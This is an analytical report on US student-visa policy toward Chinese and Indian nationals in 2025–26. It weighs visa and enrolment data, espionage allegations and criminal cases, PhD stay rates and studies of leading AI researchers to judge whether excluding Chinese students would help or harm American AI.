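| Student visas issued to | Average for 2017–19 and 2021–24 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nationals | 73,853 | 61,075 | 40,034 | −34% |
| Indian nationals | 55,717 | 58,694 | 22,149 | −62% |

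Rubio's announcement cannot explain the whole fall in visas for Chinese citizens. Visas for Indians fell nearly twice as steeply, though no American official had threatened to revoke the visas of Indian students as a group, so something that affected both countries must explain a good part of the change. The obvious candidates are the worldwide pause in visa interviews in May and June 2025 and the social media checks that followed it. China's 2024 figure was also already 17 percent below its earlier average, whereas India's was slightly above its own.

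The comparison does not rule out an effect from the announcement. India is an imperfect control, because its students may have had more to fear from other policies. About three-quarters of them study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with half of Chinese students, according to The Wire China. Graduates in these subjects can work in the United States for up to three years under Optional Practical Training, so threats to end it may have put off more Indians than Chinese. Chinese visas might have fallen by less than 34 percent without the announcement, but these figures do not show how much less.

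The counts' exact period and visa type are unclear. The College Fix says they cover the 2025–26 school year, but the centre compares them with "2024". This matters less for the comparison between China and India, provided that the centre counted both in the same way.

Enrolment figures show the same pattern. The number of Indian graduate students fell by 34 percent in 2025/26, compared with 5 percent for Chinese graduate students. India's total fell by only 6 percent because many more of its recent graduates were working on OPT.

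### New rules for all foreign students

In 2026 the administration's most concrete measures applied to foreign students of every nationality. The main one limited stays to four years. Homeland Security had proposed fixed terms in August 2025, the same week Trump defended his figure of 600,000, and TIME (2025) described the combination as "mixed signals" to Chinese nationals. The department announced the final rule on 16 July 2026, saying it closed a "loophole", according to Xinhua's *Trump administration to limit international students' stay to 4 years* (2026).

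The rule was due to take effect on 15 September. Doctoral students who needed more time would then have had to ask US Citizenship and Immigration Services for permission to stay (General, 2026, *Indian, Chinese students look beyond US as Trump tightens student visa rules*). Since a doctorate often takes longer than four years, many would have had to apply partway through their research. A court blocked the rule in September, and a federal judge struck it down in November. The government has appealed.

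In October the administration also proposed a fee for OPT. The fee would probably affect Indians most, since 182,201 of them were on OPT in 2025/26, about three times the number of Chinese.

Beijing responded more sharply to the four-year limit than it had to Rubio's announcement, which it protested in May 2025 without threatening to retaliate. The foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the new rules discriminatory and said China reserved the right to take countermeasures, according to Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*. Chen also spoke to Stephen, a Chinese student planning a doctorate in computer science in the United States, who said the limit left him with a dilemma. Rubio's plan might have covered his subject, depending on what counted as a critical field, but the four-year limit would have applied to him whatever he studied.

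## Would excluding Chinese students help or harm the United States in AI?

Excluding all Chinese students would probably do the United States more harm than good in AI. Most Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates in science and engineering are still in the United States ten years later, and American AI companies rely heavily on researchers like them. China gains from the minority who return, a few of whom have been very influential, but it can now train most of its AI researchers itself.

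The case for exclusion depends on three claims. The first is that Chinese students learn something valuable about AI in the United States. The second is that enough of it reaches the Chinese state or Chinese companies, because students take it home, steal it or hand it over under pressure. The third is that keeping students out would prevent this without doing too much harm.

### What do students learn?

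Doctoral students in AI clearly can learn a great deal. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe the career of Yang Zhilin, who took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a PhD at Carnegie Mellon. There he was the lead author of widely cited papers, written with some of the world's most influential AI researchers. He went back to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI. Its Kimi K3 model came close to the best American models at a lower cost, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*

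It is harder to say how much of this depended on being in America. Universities publish most of their AI research, and anyone in Beijing can read it. Studying in America mainly gives a student practical knowledge of how a good laboratory works, along with contacts and advice.

The most closely guarded AI knowledge is in companies. In her *Written Testimony for House Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (2025), Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who co-chaired a research security roundtable set up by Congress, said of technology in general that industry was "a much bigger target for China" than universities, because it makes actual products and keeps more of its work confidential. Student visas still matter, since many Chinese researchers at American AI companies first came to the United States to study.

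### Is every student an agent of the party?

Senator Jim Risch, who praised Rubio's plan, has made the broadest claim about coercion. At a January 2025 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China* (2025), he said that every Chinese student in the country was "an agent of the Chinese Communist Party", "whether they like it or not". His reasoning was that Chinese officials debrief students when they return, and that whatever the students have learned then belongs to the party.

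Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, answered that the United States needed "a scalpel for this, not a sledge hammer". She said China had stolen American intellectual property for decades, so America should "steal their best engineers". Risch objected that students have to go back because the Chinese government will otherwise punish their families.

The claim that Chinese students return home is wrong, at least for those with doctorates. Zuber cited a 2021 National Science Foundation study, which found that 81 percent of Chinese graduates with American doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were still in the country ten years later. Any attempt by Beijing to use families to force these graduates home is therefore mostly failing.

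Risch's worry about families is more plausible when applied to leaks of information, because a researcher who stays in California could still send files to a Chinese official who has put pressure on her parents. Zuber accepted that the Chinese government could put pressure on any student's family, but said she knew of no evidence that this had caused "any significant loss of scientific information". She called Chinese graduate students "the least risky Chinese entrants" to the country and noted that prosecutors had charged very few of them.

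Zuber had an interest in the outcome because MIT recruits many Chinese researchers. A lack of charges is also limited evidence. Jeffrey Stoff, who runs a research security centre, told Risch's committee that inspectors general often handle cases through civil or administrative channels, which leave no public record. Still, Risch offered no evidence that most students, let alone all, pass on anything of value.

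### Espionage at Stanford

The most detailed recent allegations about students and AI come from a student newspaper. In May 2025, three weeks before Rubio's announcement, The Stanford Review's *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* alleged a "widespread intelligence-gathering campaign" at the university, with AI and robotics among its main targets. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen professors, students and outside experts, most of them anonymously. The interviewees described Chinese students who report to "handlers", usually about methods, software and how laboratories work rather than classified documents.

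Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the National Security Council and one of the few named sources, said that the Chinese government knows which of its students have access to interesting technology and uses "carrots and sticks" to get it. The newspaper also reported that the China Scholarship Council, a state body, funds about 15 percent of Chinese students in America and requires recipients to report regularly on their research to Chinese diplomats.

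The report makes it credible that some students at Stanford pass on information, but it does not establish how many do, or that any specific AI technology reached China. One anonymous expert said only that "a select number" of Stanford's roughly 1,129 Chinese students were reporting to the party.

The two cases the newspaper describes at length are also poor evidence for excluding students. "Charles Chen", who pestered women researching China, had no connection to Stanford and approached them through social media, which he could have done without a visa. Chen Song was a visiting researcher who studied brain disease. Prosecutors accused her in 2020 of hiding ties to the Chinese military on her visa application, but dropped the charges in 2021.

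Stanford University said in its *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) that it was looking into the allegations and that it does no classified or secret research.

### Which criminal cases involved students, and which involved AI?

The main AI case of 2026 concerned an employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who took thousands of pages about the chips and software that the company uses to train large AI models. A jury convicted him in January on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, which require that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state, and said the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's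 *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

Ding's theft convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

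The table lists his case with others that officials, politicians or journalists have cited in the debate. The last three are the ones Riley Moore cited to support his bill.

| Case | Was the accused a student? | Did it concern AI? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI infrastructure (Linwei Ding) | No, a company engineer | Yes | Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage |
| Missile-detection technology (Chenguang Gong) | No, an engineer with US citizenship | No | 46 months in prison |
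| Hidden military ties at Stanford (Chen Song) | No, a visiting researcher | No | Charges dropped |
| Smuggling a crop pathogen, Michigan | No, though one was a university researcher | No | Two people charged |
| Photographs of troops, Michigan | Yes, five students | No | Charged |
| Drone over a naval shipyard, Virginia | Yes | No | Convicted |
| Recruiting spies, Chicago | Had first come on a student visa | No | Convicted |

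The Justice Department provided the details of Gong's case, and the president of the University of Michigan described the smuggling charges to Congress, as The Daily Signal reported. None of the seven cases involved a student stealing AI technology. These well-known cases are not a complete count, and the quiet transfers that Turpin and the anonymous Stanford sources described would rarely be prosecuted. But the case for excluding students to protect American AI has to rest mostly on activity that has not become public.

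The government's other recent AI cases mainly involve hardware. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions the detention of an Nvidia employee in Taiwan over chip smuggling and charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. A ban on students would not affect either case.

### How many graduates go home?

Returning home is legal, and it is probably the main way American training reaches China. Suppose the government bars 100 Chinese students who would otherwise have earned American doctorates in science or engineering. At a ten-year stay rate of about 80 percent, the United States loses about 80 long-term residents and avoids training about 20 people who would have left. Exclusion then helps the country only if keeping out one person who would have left is worth more than four times as much as gaining one long-term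 resident.

A newer stay rate makes exclusion look slightly worse. *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026) reports that 85 percent of Chinese citizens who had graduated about ten years earlier were living in the United States in February 2023. At that rate, the 100 barred students would include 85 future U.S. residents and 15 who would have left, some of them for countries other than China.

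This sum leaves out a good deal:

- The graduates are not recent. Those in the ten-year figure finished between 2011 and 2014. Among Chinese citizens who graduated between 2016 and 2019, 83 percent were still there after about five years, compared with 88 percent in the study that Zuber cited. The share of new Chinese doctorates who planned to stay also slipped, from 82.7 percent in 2012–15 to 78.7 percent in 2020–23, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026). More of them had a definite job or postdoctoral position, however.
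- The rates cover only doctorates. Master's graduates probably leave more often, so barring them would cost the United States fewer residents for each departure that it prevented.
- People who stay can leak secrets too, and people who leave may take home little that is not already published.
- Barred students do not stop studying. Many would train in China or another country, so exclusion would not keep all of that knowledge from the 15 or 20, and some of the other 80 or 85 might end up working for Chinese companies.

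Counting graduates also treats them all as equal, when a few matter far more than the rest. A supporter of exclusion could fairly say that one Yang Zhilin outweighs dozens of ordinary engineers, but the best of those who stay in the United States are also worth far more than the average.

### Where do the leading AI researchers work?

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied top AI researchers, using a sample of 675 whose papers had been accepted for the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

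Forty-one of the 87 worked for American companies and 40 were professors at American universities. Of the ten who went to China, two had founded companies, two held senior posts at large technology firms and five were professors at leading universities. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called the American record "honestly quite surprising" given the tension between the two countries.

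The sample includes only people who were already successful and in America in 2019, so it misses anyone who had gone home before then and anyone who never came. The number who never come seems to be growing. In an earlier version of the same research, the Paulson Institute's talent tracker, Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28 percent in 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent.

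Yet American institutions came to rely more on Chinese graduates over the same period. People with a first degree from China made up 27 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 38 percent in 2022.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) appears to point the other way. It traced the careers of 201 of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 49 had ever held an American affiliation, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two papers, bringing the total to 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations could be established, 145 had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had held an American affiliation at some point, and most of these were now in China.

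The two studies are compatible because they sampled different people. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and looked at where they went. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so naturally most of them live in China. The DeepSeek figures measure how much a leading Chinese company depends on American training, not how often Chinese students go home.

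The evidence is mixed. More than half of DeepSeek's researchers with known careers had no foreign affiliation, so excluding students would not have stopped the company from hiring a strong team. But the 80 with American experience were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China. American experience may have helped DeepSeek more than one would guess from the headcount. It is also possible that the best Chinese researchers were the most likely to go abroad.

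Other researchers are also returning to China. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* cites a Stanford study that found the number of scientists moving back rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. These figures cover every field and returns from any country, and the number of Chinese scientists abroad also grew over those years, so they do not measure how likely an AI researcher is to leave the United States.

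### What did earlier restrictions do?

The best available study, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), covers the years just before Trump issued Proclamation 10043 in 2020. It used online CVs to compare ethnically Chinese science students with others before and after 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to worsen. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start an American PhD, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country.

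The researchers also found that, amid the tension, scientists in China cited American work less, but those who had relied on it most published no less than before. In the United States, ethnically Chinese scientists published 2 to 6 percent less than comparable colleagues. The United States therefore lost some students and some research, while China's output did not measurably fall.

These results are about the effect of a hostile climate on science as a whole, not the effect of a ban on AI. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names, and students of Chinese descent who were not from China were also put off, so people were probably responding to hostility and not only to visa rules. This suggests that a well-publicized announcement like Rubio's could do damage even if officials revoked few visas.

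There are estimates of the 2020 proclamation's reach, but apparently no good study of its effect on research. CSET estimated that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and technology. CSET had low confidence in this range, which it based on data from before the pandemic. Consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in 2021, according to The PIE News, not counting people who decided not to apply.

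One of those refused was a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transportation, who had gone home to visit her family. The PIE News reported that she had to continue her course remotely. She had already spent years in an American laboratory, so the refusal did little to stop knowledge from reaching China and made the United States less likely to benefit from her expertise.

Simon (2026) accepts in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that limiting access may weaken China. But like Cole McFaul, he sees openness as America's main advantage, and argues that recent policies have narrowed it. The Hoover researchers' findings support a similar conclusion. According to a Hoover Institution summary, visa restrictions might speed up China's own training of researchers while reducing American influence.

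China can already train AI engineers at home. Writers in The Stanford Review, the newspaper that published the espionage allegations, have argued that Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities now produce AI engineers as good as those from Stanford and MIT. They relied on their own experience and on conversations with other researchers, but DeepSeek's hiring is consistent with their claim. As Chinese universities improve, excluding Chinese students from American ones will do less to limit China's supply of AI engineers.

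### Would narrower limits work better?

Kurt Campbell would rather admit Chinese students in the humanities than in physics. In June 2024 he also said that America should recruit its foreign scientists from India instead (Dawn's *US needs Chinese students in humanities, not sciences*). Selecting students by subject in this way would harm American AI nearly as much as a complete ban, because it would exclude almost every Chinese student who might become an AI researcher.

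India would also struggle to fill the gap. Chinese citizens on temporary visas earned 23,345 American doctorates in science and engineering between 2020 and 2023, and Indians earned 9,345. To replace the Chinese graduates, India would have to supply about three and a half times as many as it does now. Indian graduates are also less likely to be in America ten years later (75 percent, compared with 85 percent of Chinese graduates), and fewer Indians are now getting student visas.

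Another option is to exclude students based on their funding. In WORLD's *Experts warn China uses students to steal U.S. research*, FDD's Jack Burnham said that the vast majority of Chinese students are not stealing secrets, but that those on China Scholarship Council grants face a lot of pressure to share what they learn. A rule about these grants would be much easier to apply than one about party connections, and it would leave most Chinese students alone. It would no doubt exclude some harmless students, and Burnham added that students without grants can also feel the pressure.

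MIT screens researchers mainly by institution and employer. Zuber testified that it takes no postdoctoral researchers from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the military. It also refuses to appoint postdocs or visiting researchers who belong to China's armed forces or work for its military and security institutions. She admitted that not everyone from the seven universities is a risk, but thought the risks of taking researchers from them outweighed the benefits. She also wanted the government to publish its criteria under Proclamation 10043, so that universities could avoid recruiting people it would turn away.

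These limits fit the evidence on military ties best, and the United States would lose little AI talent because of them. They would not affect graduates like Yang, who went home to start a company, because he came from Tsinghua, which is not one of the seven. To keep people like him, the United States would have to make staying more attractive. Zuber proposed giving permanent residence to foreign students who complete a doctorate in science or engineering.
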